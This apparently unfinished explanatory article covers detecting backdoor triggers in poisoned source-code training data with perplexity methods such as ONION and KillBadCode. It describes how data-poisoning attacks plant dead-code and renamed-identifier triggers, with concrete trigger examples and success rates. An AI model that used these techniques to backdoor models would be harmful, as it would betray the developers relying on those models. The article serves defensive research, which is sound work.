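# Finding trigger tokens in poisoned source code by naturalness and perplexity

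## Poisoned training code, trigger tokens and perplexity

Neural code models learn from large collections of source code. Programmers use them to search for snippets, spot defects, recognise duplicated code and write new code. Much of the training data comes from public repositories, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can poison the data by planting altered examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. A backdoor is especially hard to notice because the model works normally until its input contains a particular token, name or statement (the trigger), and then it gives the output the attacker wanted.

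One way to find a trigger is to look for code that is hard to predict. People write code repetitively, so a language model of ordinary code can predict much of what comes next in a file. Code that an attacker has inserted may fit its surroundings badly, and the model will then assign it a low probability. Several detectors use this idea, differing mostly in whether they score single tokens, whole lines, or a token's effect summed over an entire dataset. All of them face the difficulty that honest programmers also write plenty of strange code.

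### How a poisoned sample works

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) defines a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation t turns a program x into a slightly different program t(x), and the target operation r turns the correct output y into the attacker's chosen output r(y). A poisoned sample is a training pair (t(x), r(y)). A model F that trains on enough of these pairs learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's output. The backdoor's success rate is the probability, over ordinary inputs x, that F(t(x)) = r(y).

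The target can be the same answer for every input, as when a malware classifier labels any program containing the trigger as safe. It can also depend on the correct answer. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give the example of a model that describes code in English and, when the trigger is present, adds "This method is thread safe" before its usual description.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, show an attack on defect detection, where a model labels a function as defective or non-defective. Their example function opens a connection with SSLv2, an insecure version of the protocol. The poisoned model correctly labels the function defective, but changes the label to non-defective when the statement `int ret_val_ = 1726` is added, even though the statement does not affect the rest of the function. Li and colleagues report an average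 success rate of 98.3% over three tasks with 2% of the training data poisoned.

Testing a finished model on normal data will not catch this. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the detector KillBadCode, compared clean and backdoored models for clone detection, the task of deciding whether two code snippets do the same job. On clean test data, the clean model scored 98.71% and the backdoored models averaged 98.20%. On inputs containing the trigger, the backdoored models gave the attacker's answer every time.

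In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Acting before training keeps the backdoored model from ever going into use, but some of these defences take a lot of computation. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two detectors that came to code from image recognition, first train a model on the suspect data and then look for outliers in its internal representations. The defender therefore has to train once on data that may be poisoned and again on whatever passes the filter. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the first run took between 33 minutes and a little over 24 hours, depending on the task. A perplexity detector can skip that run because it needs only a language model of ordinary code, which can be small.

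Finding the trigger is more useful than finding a single poisoned sample, because one trigger may appear in hundreds or thousands of samples. If its text stays the same, a defender who knows it can search for the other samples that contain it. The defender should then delete those samples entirely because, as Sun and colleagues point out, removing only the trigger leaves a clean program with a false label.

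### Dead code and altered names

Sun and colleagues sort the attacks into two families, insertion and renaming. An insertion attack typically adds dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose result nothing uses:

`if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`

The function `rand()` never returns a negative number, so the message never prints and the program behaves as before. Compilers routinely remove dead code, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that they fail to remove such statements in quite easy cases. The industrial compiler clang/LLVM, at its highest optimisation level, cannot determine that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, and the Java verifier JBMC, a much heavier tool, could not prove it either.

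A renaming attack changes an identifier, the name of a function or variable, and leaves the statements alone. For example, it might rename the function `get_credential` to `get_credential_rb`, where the two letters `rb` are the trigger. The program still behaves the same way.

The two triggers pose rather different problems for a detector. The dead statement is long, and most of its parts (`if`, `print`, the brackets) are among the most common in any program, so it is the combination or its place in the function that is unusual. With `_rb`, the unusual part is one small piece of text in an otherwise unchanged line. Dividing triggers into two families is also a simplification. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) classifies them by several aspects, and a trigger can even be something that the input already contained. But perplexity detectors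 have mostly been tested on these two families, using a few published attacks.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's attack, which later papers call BNC, uses dead code. *You See What I Want You to See* (Wan and colleagues, 2022) also uses dead code, but against code search, where a model ranks snippets by how well they match an English query. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues) introduces BadCode, which attacks the same task by changing names in the code. Li and colleagues' CodePoisoner includes several strategies, but the KillBadCode experiments use only renaming.

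| Test attack | What the poisoned code contains | What changes from sample to sample |
|---|---|---|
| BNC (Fixed) | One dead statement, such as `while random() > 68: print("warning")` | Nothing |
| BNC (Grammar) | An `if` or `while` with an impossible condition, such as `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");` | The condition and the message |
| Logging code, fixed | `import logging`, then a loop over `range(0)` that would log "Test message: aaaaa" | Nothing |
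| Logging code, grammar | A similar loop that never runs | The loop bound, the log level and the letters in the message |
| BadCode (Fixed) | One token, such as `rb`, added to an existing name | Only the name that receives it |
| BadCode (Mixed) | One of `rb`, `xt`, `il`, `ite` or `wb`, added to an existing name | The token and the name |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | An identifier replaced by the attacker's own, such as `testo_init` for a method | Only the name that it replaces |

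A "grammar" here is a small set of rules that generates random statements of one general shape. A trigger generated this way has no single text to search for, which makes it harder to clean a dataset by pattern matching.

People notice some of these triggers much more readily than others. In the BadCode study, Sun and colleagues gave six computer science undergraduates 100 snippets for each attack, 25 of them with a trigger, and asked which ones an attacker had altered. By majority vote, the three students who had first learned about backdoors in text recognised the grammar-generated logging code almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, but scored only 0.43 on BadCode's mixed tokens and 0.46 on its fixed token. The gap is wide, though the panel was tiny. The scores are little help in predicting how a language model would rank the same triggers, since a suffix that a reader skims over can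 still be a very improbable token.

### Tokens, n-grams and perplexity

A language model takes code as a sequence of tokens: keywords, operators, brackets, names, or pieces of names. A program called the tokeniser decides where each token begins and ends. For this reason, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, ran some of their comparisons with two tokenisers. One belongs to a large language model and may split a variable name such as `get_credential_rb` into several tokens, one of which can be `rb`. The other follows the rules of Python and keeps the name whole, so `rb` is only part of a token.

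The model gives each token a probability based on what comes before it, and the probability of a snippet c with N tokens is the product:

p(c) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × … × p(t_N | t₁ … t_(N−1))

An n-gram model shortens the context. It predicts each token from only the n−1 tokens before it, and it gets its probabilities by counting. For a 4-gram model, the probability of a token d after the tokens a, b and c is

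p(d | a b c) = count(a b c d) / count(a b c)

If the training code contains `for ( int` 1,000 times and `i` comes next in 600 of them, then `i` has probability 0.6 in that position. A sequence that never occurred in training would get probability zero, so practical n-gram models reserve a little probability for unseen sequences. Large neural models such as CodeLlama use a far longer context, but they also produce one probability per token, so the measures below apply to them in the same way.

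A token's surprise is −log₂ p, in bits. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over the snippet:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | the tokens before it)

Perplexity turns the average back into a number of choices:

perplexity = 2^H

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for text that the model predicts with certainty. Researchers call code natural when it has low perplexity.

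For example, if a snippet has four tokens, each with probability 1/4, every token carries 2 bits. The cross-entropy is then 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4, equivalent to four equally likely options at each step. If a foreign token with probability 1/1024 is inserted between the second and third tokens, it carries 10 bits. It also changes the context for the next token, whose probability falls from 1/4 to 1/64, or 6 bits. The five tokens now carry 2 + 2 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 22 bits, which raises the mean to 4.4 bits per token and the perplexity to about 21.

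Of the 14 bits that the insertion added, 4 come from a neighbouring token that is not part of the trigger. This also happens in real code, where it can affect more tokens, because in a 4-gram model the inserted token is part of the context for each of the next three. A detector that picked out the most surprising tokens could easily flag one next to the trigger instead of the trigger itself.

The short snippet also makes detection easier in this example. If the same foreign token were inserted into a function of 100 tokens at 2 bits each, and made one neighbour harder to predict by the same amount, the mean would rise from 2 bits to about 2.12 and perplexity from 4 to about 4.3. That change is well within the normal variation between functions. The perplexity of a whole file is therefore a weak sign of poisoning, so token-level detectors compare the file with and without each token. The drop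 in perplexity or cross-entropy when a token is removed is its deletion score.

Published formulas vary a little. Tsai and colleagues use natural logarithms and raise e to the average, which gives the same perplexity. Yuan and colleagues write cross-entropy as a sum, without dividing by the number of tokens. A sum tends to grow with the length of the code, however ordinary the code is, so the mean is better for comparing snippets of different lengths.

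### Scoring a detector

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that a detector flags. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either is low.

Precision depends heavily on the share of poisoned samples in the dataset. Sun and colleagues report that KillBadCode reached 100% recall with an FPR of 3.81% on a defect-detection dataset with BadCode's fixed token. At those rates, if 1% of 100,000 samples were poisoned, the detector would flag all 1,000 poisoned samples and 3,772 of the 99,000 clean ones, giving a precision of 21%. If half the samples were poisoned, precision would be 96.3%. Sun and colleagues report a precision of 96.42% for this test, although they state that they poisoned 1% of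 the training samples. Their other precision figures are also close to what an even mix would produce. Recall and FPR do not depend on the mix in this way, so they are safer to compare across papers.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the trained model gives the attacker's output. A good defence lowers it, but not necessarily to zero. In Sun and colleagues' defect-detection tests, backdoored models had an average ASR of 99.24%, while models trained on clean data still averaged 30.82% because they often mislabel defective code. On that task, an ASR of around 30% after cleaning would mean that the backdoor is gone.

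Code search needs another measure because the model returns a ranking instead of a single answer. Wan and colleagues use the average normalised rank, which is the average position of the attacker's snippet as a percentage of the full list. Unlike with ASR, a lower value means a more successful attack. One of their models, a recurrent network, ranked the chosen snippets at 50.37% before the attack and at 4.43% after it.

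### What "detection" can mean

Papers on poisoned code use the word "detection" for at least three tasks: deciding whether a dataset is poisoned, flagging the poisoned samples, and locating the trigger inside a sample. Li and colleagues combine all three in one rule for their detector, CodeDetector. If it finds any triggers, the dataset and every sample containing them are considered poisoned; otherwise, the dataset is considered clean. All three results therefore depend on the list of triggers. One ordinary token on that list causes every clean sample containing it to be flagged, and one missing trigger can cause a poisoned dataset to be judged clean.

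KillBadCode does not really try to determine whether a dataset is poisoned. It ranks tokens by how suspicious they are and always takes the top ten, the number at which recall levelled off in Sun and colleagues' tests. It would also list ten tokens for a clean dataset, so the list is not in itself evidence of poisoning. The method makes sense for a defender who already suspects the data, as Sun and colleagues assume.

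DePA, a detector by Tsai and colleagues that scores whole lines of code, is also much better at locating dead code in poisoned samples than at telling those samples from clean ones. On datasets with 5% poisoned samples, it averaged 0.85 for locating the dead code. Its average F1 score for identifying poisoned samples was 0.28, compared with about 0.10 for flagging every sample. The gap arises because DePA compares each line with the other lines of the same file. A planted line often stands out most, but a clean file can also have a line that stands out, and DePA flags it by the same test. DePA is therefore very useful to a reviewer who already knows that a file is bad, but much less useful for deciding which of a million files to discard.

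## How predictable human-written code is

Perplexity detectors rely on a finding from research unrelated to security. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the statistical methods that had worked for speech recognition and translation would also work for programs. They suspected that working programmers use little of the enormous variety that programming languages allow.

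### Java against English

Hindle and colleagues studied ten open-source Java projects, ranging in size from the logging library Log4J (about 69,000 lines) to Eclipse-E4 (1.5 million lines), and two standard collections of English text. They removed the comments from the code and trained n-gram models with n from 1 to 10. For each project, they trained on 90% of the lines, measured cross-entropy on the other 10%, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

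English fell from about 10 bits per token at n = 1 to just under 8 at n = 10. Java fell to between 3 and 4 bits, and in some cases below 2. Just under 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among roughly 256 equally likely tokens, and 3 to 4 bits to choosing among 8 to 16. If every distinct token in a Java project were equally likely, Java would have 13 to 17 bits per token.

The Java curve drops steeply at first and is nearly flat from n = 3 or 4, so a detector can use a small model that needs little compute and still captures most of the regularity that counting can. KillBadCode uses n = 4. The flattening point depends on the data, though. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) pooled functions from thousands of repositories and found that the curve flattened only at n = 6.

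Distant tokens still matter. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² different three-token sequences, so most longer sequences in new code never appeared in training, and a model that only counts sequences has no counts for them. For example, the dead statement `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` is odd because it pairs `rand` with `< 0`. A 4-gram model predicts the `0` from the three tokens before it, which are `(`, `)` and `<`. The window excludes `rand`, and `() < 0` is a common test in clean code. The model can still give this statement a low probability, but not because the condition is impossible.

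### Syntax, habit and local repetition

Hindle and colleagues worried that they might only have measured the simplicity of Java's grammar, so they trained a 3-gram model on each project and scored the other nine with it. Every project was more predictable under the model trained on its own code than under a model trained on another project. They found much the same pattern across ten categories of Ubuntu applications. The models therefore capture something beyond grammar, but this test doesn't measure how much, because a model could get most of its low score from brackets and semicolons and still do a little better on its own project.

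Rahman (2018), in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, measured how much syntax contributes to predictability in 134 projects across seven languages. Separators, keywords and operators made up 59% of Java tokens, and the share ranged from 41% in Ruby to 61% in C#. Removing them raised the cross-entropy of Java by 90% for 3-grams and roughly doubled it for longer ones. At n = 3, English needed 2.7 times as many bits per token as Java, but only 1.4 times as many after Rahman removed the syntax tokens from Java and the usual filler words from English. Programmers' English on the question site Stack Overflow came within 10 to 20% of code.

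Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, concluded that code without its syntax tokens is only slightly more repetitive than English. "Slightly" seems to me to understate the difference somewhat, because the measure is logarithmic. If code took 6 bits per token and English took 1.4 times as many, predicting the next token would be like choosing among 64 equally likely options for code and about 340 for English.

 

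*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, a 2018 paper, also found that Java remained significantly more repetitive than English after accounting for grammar in several ways.

Some of the remaining predictability comes from nearby repetition. A programmer who names a variable `invoice_total` will probably use it again within a few lines, even if nobody else has ever used that name. Tu and colleagues called this property localness and modeled it by adding a cache of counts from the surrounding code to an ordinary n-gram model. According to the blog post *On the "naturalness" of buggy code* (2016), the model relies on the global counts when the preceding tokens have appeared only a few times in the cache, and on the local counts when they have appeared often. Hellendoorn and Devanbu later extended the idea to nested scopes.

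Localness can help or hurt a detector. Without a cache, an n-gram model can keep giving a benign local name a low probability however often the file repeats it. With a cache, the model also gives the attacker's name a higher probability after its first appearance. The same problem arises on a larger scale if the language model is trained on the suspect dataset, because a fixed trigger in thousands of samples is itself a strong regularity. This is a good reason to train on a clean seed set, meaning code that the defender trusts. But Hindle and colleagues' cross-project test suggests that the less the seed set resembles the suspect code, the higher the perplexity of benign code will be.

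### Names carry most of the surprise

Improta and colleagues separated names from structure by replacing every identifier and literal with a placeholder for its role, such as "parameter" or "variable". The cross-entropy of human-written Python fell from 5.06 bits per token to about 0.95, and that of C from 4.61 to about 0.85. Around four fifths of the cross-entropy therefore came from the programmer's choice of names and values, and the rest from the code's structure.

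In Rahman's corpus, 53% of Python tokens were syntax. If the 4.1 bits per token that disappeared under masking all belonged to the other 47%, an average name or literal would carry nearly 9 bits. This estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, because it mixes two corpora and two ways of splitting code. Still, it suggests that the foreign token in the earlier worked example, which carried 10 bits and stood out because its neighbours carried 2, would be unremarkable as a name in a real function.

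Unusual names are also common. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) points out that developers can create any identifier they like, and Rahman's 25 million tokens of C included 938,434 distinct ones. Renaming attacks such as BadCode and CodePoisoner put their triggers in identifiers.

### Scoring a name that the model has never seen

An n-gram model needs a rule for sequences with a count of zero, and that rule largely decides how suspicious a rare token looks. The simplest one, add-one smoothing, pretends that every possible continuation occurred once more than it did:

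p(d | a b c) = (count(a b c d) + 1) / (count(a b c) + V)

Here V is the number of distinct tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose V is 10,000 and the context `a b c` occurred 100 times, 60 of them followed by `d`. Without smoothing, `d` has a probability of 0.6 and a surprisal of 0.7 bits. Add-one smoothing lowers its probability to 0.006 and raises its surprisal to 7.4 bits, so even familiar code looks surprising. A token that never followed this context gets 13.3 bits.

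Hindle and colleagues found that this family of methods overemphasised surprises, and got better results with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing. It takes a little probability away from the sequences it has seen and falls back on shorter contexts for the rest. In the fallback, a token's probability depends on how many different contexts it has appeared in, instead of its total count. This could matter for a trigger like `rb`. Python programmers often write `"rb"` to open a file for binary reading, so the token may be frequent overall, but it nearly always follows a quotation mark. Kneser-Ney would therefore give it a low probability at the end of a function name.

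None of this helps with a token that is missing from the vocabulary. Hindle and colleagues set aside a small probability for all unknown tokens together. If the tokeniser keeps names whole, CodePoisoner's `testo_init` and an honest programmer's new method name are both unknown, so they get the same score in the same context.

Subword tokenisers avoid this by splitting rare names into common pieces. As an invented example, suppose a tokeniser splits `get_credential_rb` into `get` (3 bits), `_credential` (8 bits) and `_rb` (11 bits). The trigger `_rb` now has its own score, and a detector can remove it while keeping the rest of the name. Unfortunately, harmless endings such as `_v2` or a company's initials also get their own scores. Splitting also changes the number of tokens in the average, so per-token perplexities from different tokenisers are not comparable.

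### Surprise without an attacker

Ray and colleagues (2015, *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*) examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and found that buggy code tended to be less predictable (higher in entropy) than ordinary code. Its entropy fell once developers had fixed it. Inspecting the highest-entropy lines was about as effective, for the same inspection effort, as using the bug finders PMD and FindBugs.

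This result is encouraging for bug hunting, but it complicates poison detection because some of the most surprising lines in a clean dataset will be accidental bugs. Defect-detection datasets are especially awkward because they include defective functions on purpose. The effect is only a tendency, though. Improta and colleagues cite work by Jesse and colleagues in which simple one-statement bugs could be as natural as their fixes.

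Predictability also depends on the programming language. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compared perplexity across languages using 18 models, and Shell scripts had the highest median perplexity under every model. A perplexity cut-off chosen on Java would probably flag a lot of harmless Shell code.

### Code written by language models

Hindle and colleagues could assume that people had written the code in their corpora, but anyone collecting code from public repositories today can't. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to estimate that, by the end of 2024, AI was generating over 30% of the Python functions from GitHub users in the United States. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites GitHub's figure that more than 1.1 million public repositories adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025.

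Improta and colleagues paired each of 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three language models had written from the same description. They then trained separate n-gram models on the human code and on each language model's code. DeepSeek-Coder's output was the most predictable in all three languages, with a cross-entropy of 3.43 bits per token in Java against 4.33 for human code. But model-written code was not always more predictable than human code. GPT-3.5's Python had a cross-entropy of 5.26 bits, above the human 5.06, and Qwen2.5-Coder's C was practically level with human C. Human code had the highest cross-entropy in every language only after names were masked, and then by a fraction of a bit.

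The larger differences appeared when a model trained on one author's code scored another author's. The middle column below converts Improta and colleagues' bits per token into perplexity.

| Language | Perplexity of human code, model trained on human code | Perplexity of human code, model trained on machine-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | about 33 | 88–89 |
| Java | about 20 | 45–55 |
| C | about 24 | 96–143 |

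A detector with a machine-written seed set would thus assign ordinary human code two to six times the perplexity that a detector with a human-written seed set would. The increase was much smaller for machine-written code under a human-written seed set, so human code looks like the safer choice. A mixed dataset still has more than one normal level of perplexity, so a single cut-off will flag some authors' code more readily than others'.

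Machine-written code might even make some triggers easier to find. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites earlier work in which such code had more uniform perplexity, so an odd token should stand out more. That is a guess, since Improta and colleagues studied code quality and did not plant triggers. Their generators are also old by now. They ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but only to look for defects and security problems, so the naturalness of code from current models could be rather different.

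### The detection hypothesis

The argument behind perplexity detection has three premises:

1. A language model trained on trusted code predicts other clean code well.
2. The same model predicts triggers badly.
3. The difference is larger than the ordinary variation within clean code.

There is good evidence that clean code is predictable on average. Rahman reproduced the basic pattern in seven languages, and researchers have since debated how much of this predictability comes from syntax. Average predictability depends, though, on how closely the trusted code matches the code under test.

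The naturalness studies did not test whether triggers are hard to predict. Ray and colleagues' work on bugs makes it plausible that code which doesn't belong tends to be hard to predict, but an attacker can choose the trigger, unlike a bug, which is accidental.

The claim about the size of the gap is the weakest of the three, at least for triggers in names. Names are already the most surprising tokens in code written by honest programmers, and the normal level of surprise varies by project, language and author. Comparing a file with and without one token removes much of that variation, because the project, language and author stay the same, but it does not separate an attacker's odd name from an honest programmer's odd name in the same file.

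## Deleting one token at a time: ONION applied to code

The idea of comparing a text with and without one token comes from *ONION* (2020), which used it to protect models that classify English film reviews, tweets and news articles. Qi, Chen and colleagues had noticed that almost every attack on such models inserted an out-of-place word or sentence into an otherwise normal text. One attack used "cf" as its trigger, as in "I really love cf this 3D movie". An ordinary language model gives "cf" a very low probability there.

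### The original method on English text

ONION guards a model that is already in use and may contain a backdoor. Before a sentence reaches that model, ONION computes its perplexity p₀ with a separate language model, GPT-2. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The deletion score of word i, which Qi and colleagues call its suspicion score, is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

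A trigger such as "cf" makes the sentence harder to predict, so removing it sharply lowers the perplexity and gives the trigger a large score. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes on the rest of the sentence. Qi and colleagues required the threshold to be positive and used validation data to make it as small as they could without hurting accuracy on normal sentences.

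ONION never has to decide whether a sentence is poisoned. This makes the task much easier, because a review that loses one harmless word usually keeps its classification.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks on three datasets. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal sentences by about one point. In one case, where the classifier BERT rated film reviews and the trigger was a single rare word, ONION removed the trigger from 690 of the 912 poisoned sentences. The attack succeeded every time the trigger survived, and 18% of the time after ONION had removed it.

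ONION also removed at least one word from 524 of the 1,821 clean sentences. Most of the removed words were rare, and losing them did little harm. Such mistakes matter more when a defender is cleaning a dataset. Discarding every sentence in which ONION removed something would have caught 78% of the poisoned sentences but also thrown away 29% of the clean ones.

ONION was less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". On film reviews with BERT, it cut the attack's success rate by 24 points, compared with 62 points for the rare word. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean the training data instead of the inputs, the success rate fell by only 3 points for the sentence but 87 for the word. They explain that ONION deletes only some of the words in the sentence, and the model then learns to treat the remaining words as the trigger.

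They also tried a genetic algorithm that searches for a set of words to delete together, but judged it no better overall and much slower. Against sentence triggers, however, it beat plain ONION in eight of nine tests. On tweets with BERT, for example, it cut the attack's success rate by 84 points, compared with 41 for plain ONION. It also lost roughly 3 to 12 points of accuracy on normal sentences, while plain ONION lost less than 2. So there was already some evidence from English that deleting several words at once works better against triggers made of several words.

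### Moving ONION to code

The obvious change is to replace GPT-2 with a model of code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses CodeGPT, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on source code. It keeps the score fᵢ unchanged and uses ONION to test triggers that adapt to each program. Sun and colleagues used the much larger CodeLlama-7b in their KillBadCode experiments.

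It is less clear what ONION should count as a "word" in code, and the choice can affect whether a trigger looks suspicious. A subword tokeniser that splits off BadCode's `_rb` lets ONION delete the suffix alone. If the tokeniser keeps names whole, ONION can only delete the entire name, which turns `def get_credential_rb(self):` into `def (self):`. This is invalid Python, so perplexity may well rise. The poisoned name would then get a negative score, so it would look innocent. Sun and colleagues compared tokenisers only for their own detector, so the size of the effect on ONION is unknown.

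A third change comes from the new purpose. To filter training data, the defender needs a verdict on each sample, and ONION supplies only scores for words. Researchers who have used it as a sample detector on English text have filled this gap in different ways:

- *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) counts a sentence as poisoned if any word scores above the threshold.
- *Two-in-One* (2023) replaces perplexity with cross-entropy and takes the mean score over the whole output.
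- *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) gives each text an anomaly score based on a large change in perplexity after a deletion.

These are really different detectors, and results from one say little about another.

Papers even disagree about the threshold. Sun and colleagues set it to 0 and attribute this value to the ONION paper, although Qi and colleagues describe a positive threshold tuned on validation data. *MSDT* (2022), which describes another defence for text, gives ONION a range from −100 to 0. How much this matters depends on how a single deletion changes the average.

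### The arithmetic of a deletion

Suppose a snippet has N tokens with a mean surprise of H bits. One of them carries s bits, and deleting it adds c bits in total to the surprise of the tokens that remain. If the deletion makes them easier to predict, c is negative. The total surprise before the deletion is NH, and afterwards it is NH − s + c, spread over N − 1 tokens. Subtracting the new mean from the old one gives

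fall in cross-entropy = (s − c − H) / (N − 1)

Perplexity rises and falls with cross-entropy, so ONION's score fᵢ always has the same sign as this expression.

In the five-token example from the first section, s = 10, H = 4.4 and c = −4, so the fall is (10 + 4 − 4.4) / 4 = 2.4 bits. This is the method at its best, because the token's own surprise and its effect on its neighbour both raise the score.

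With a threshold of 0, however, a token counts as a trigger whenever s is greater than H + c. If deleting a token never affected its neighbours, every token with above-average surprise would be flagged, and almost any snippet has at least one. In real code, most tokens make their neighbours easier to predict, so c is often positive and keeps the scores of many ordinary tokens below 0, but it will usually be too small for some. Unlike a threshold of 0, a tuned positive threshold leaves a margin for these tokens.

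The divisor N − 1 also makes a foreign token's score shrink as the function gets longer. In the 100-token function from the first section, the same foreign token scores only about 0.12 bits, and ONION's score, measured in perplexity, falls from about 17 to 0.3. A threshold tuned on short film reviews would therefore be useless for long functions, and any single threshold treats functions of different lengths unequally.

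### Why dead code defeats it

Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short C function into which they inserted this statement:

`if (exp(0.94) >= 11) printf("exception");`

Every trigger token scored below 0, while two ordinary tokens at the start of the function, `static` and `uint8_t`, scored above 0. At a threshold of 0, ONION would delete harmless tokens and leave the trigger intact.

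The reason is that the tokens of the statement predict one another. After `if` a bracket is almost certain, after `printf (` a piece of text is likely, and every opening bracket makes a closing one more probable. Deleting one token takes this support away from the others:

| Deleted token | What remains of the statement |
|---|---|
| `if` | `(exp(0.94) >= 11) printf("exception");` |
| `exp` | `if ((0.94) >= 11) printf("exception");` |
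| The bracket after `0.94` | `if (exp(0.94 >= 11) printf("exception");` |
| `>=` | `if (exp(0.94) 11) printf("exception");` |
| `"exception"` | `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) printf();` |

Only the version without `exp` would still compile, and it compares one number with another for no reason. By contrast, removing `static` from the start of the function leaves an ordinary C function. The model also has no earlier code to predict `static` from, so the token is probably rather surprising.

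Suppose the function has 40 tokens with a mean of 3 bits, and `>=` itself has 3 bits. Deleting it raises the `11` from 5 bits to 9 and the bracket after it from 1 bit to 2, so c = 5. The deletion score is (3 − 5 − 3) / 39, or about −0.13 bits, as expected for a token that belongs there.

Suppose the 14 tokens of the statement carry 63 bits in total, and that deleting them all together makes the next line 3 bits easier to predict. The same calculation for a block of tokens then gives (63 + 3 − 14 × 3) / 26, a fall of about 0.92 bits. The statement as a whole clearly stands out, even though none of its tokens does individually. Sun and colleagues likewise found that perplexity was higher with the dead statement than without it in 20 poisoned snippets.

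Running ONION repeatedly would not solve this. If every single deletion makes the code less natural, a procedure that evaluates one deletion at a time will never make the first. The genetic algorithm's results on English sentences fit this explanation, since the algorithm could delete several words before comparing perplexities.

The illustration covers only one snippet. A dead statement with one bizarre element, such as the logging message "Test message: aaaaa", could contain a token that scores above 0. Sun and colleagues also trained a separate language model for this example, so it doesn't show how CodeLlama-7b would have scored the same tokens.

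### Twenty tests with CodeLlama

For their main comparison, Sun and colleagues ran ONION with CodeLlama-7b against five attacks on each of four tasks: defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair. The false positive rate ranged from 34% to 86% and recall from 7% to 49%. The averages over the four tasks are:

| Attack | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Fixed), one added token | 42% | 72% |
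| BadCode (Mixed), one of five added tokens | 31% | 65% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable), a replaced name | 29% | 81% |
| BNC (Fixed), one dead statement | 28% | 69% |
| BNC (Grammar), varying dead statements | 28% | 69% |

BadCode's fixed token has the highest recall, as expected for a trigger that ONION can remove by deleting one token. The other attacks have similar recall to one another, but recall for a single attack varies a lot between tasks. Recall for BNC's fixed statement, for example, was 14% in defect detection and code repair, but 43% in clone detection and code search.

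Detection with ONION took between 17 and 43 hours, depending on the task. ONION scores the original snippet and then a version with each token deleted, so a function of 200 tokens needs 201 passes through a model with seven billion parameters. On defect detection, ONION took more than 23 hours, while spectral signatures took 36 minutes, including the time to train a model on the poisoned data. One attraction of perplexity was that it avoids this training, but using a large scoring model cancels the time saved.

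ONION did worse than random guessing in all 20 tests, with recall below the false positive rate each time. Discarding the samples it didn't flag would have worked better than discarding the flagged ones. A useless detector should flag poisoned and clean samples about equally often. To do consistently worse, ONION must have been less likely to flag a sample because it was poisoned.

That is hard to reconcile with a rule that flags a sample if any token scores high. A poisoned function keeps nearly all of its original tokens, so a token that was suspicious before the attack will usually still be suspicious afterwards. The trigger raises the mean H, which can push a few borderline tokens below 0, but in a function of ordinary length this shift is small and can hardly explain gaps of 30 to 50 points. On English, the same rule would have flagged far more poisoned sentences than clean ones.

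The false positive rates are also odd. In clone detection they ranged from 34% to 82% across attacks, but with a fixed model and threshold they should hardly change. ONION scores each snippet separately, and Sun and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training samples, so the clean samples should be nearly the same for every attack.

Sun and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they used token scores to decide which samples were poisoned, and refer readers to their code repository for the parameter settings. Several rules could produce part of the pattern. They may have counted a poisoned sample as found only if ONION picked out the real trigger, but counted a clean sample as flagged if ONION picked out any token. This would fit their remark that ONION easily misses the actual trigger tokens. They may also have pooled the suspicious tokens from the whole dataset and flagged every sample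 that contained one, which would let the false positive rate change with the attack.

Averaging the scores, as in *Two-in-One*, could also reverse the result for dead code. In the mean of all the deletion scores in a snippet, above-average and below-average surprises cancel out, leaving only the average of −c, divided by N − 1. A statement whose tokens strongly predict each other could then make a poisoned function look less suspicious than a clean one. But this would not explain why the lone suffix `rb` also had a recall below the false positive rate.

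The precision figures are also confusing because they imply different shares of poisoned samples. For BadCode's fixed token in defect detection, Sun and colleagues report a recall of 35.02%, a false positive rate of 67.64% and a precision of 9.41%, which are consistent only if about 17% of the samples were poisoned. The other ONION tests imply shares of up to about a third, and KillBadCode's figures for the same datasets imply roughly half.

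Until someone publishes the verdict rule, the 20 tests are best read as evidence that one version of ONION failed badly, not as a measure of what the method can do on code. The choice of CodeLlama may have contributed to the failure. KillBadCode also flagged the great majority of clean samples when Sun and colleagues tried CodeLlama as its scoring model.

### Tests by authors without a perplexity detector

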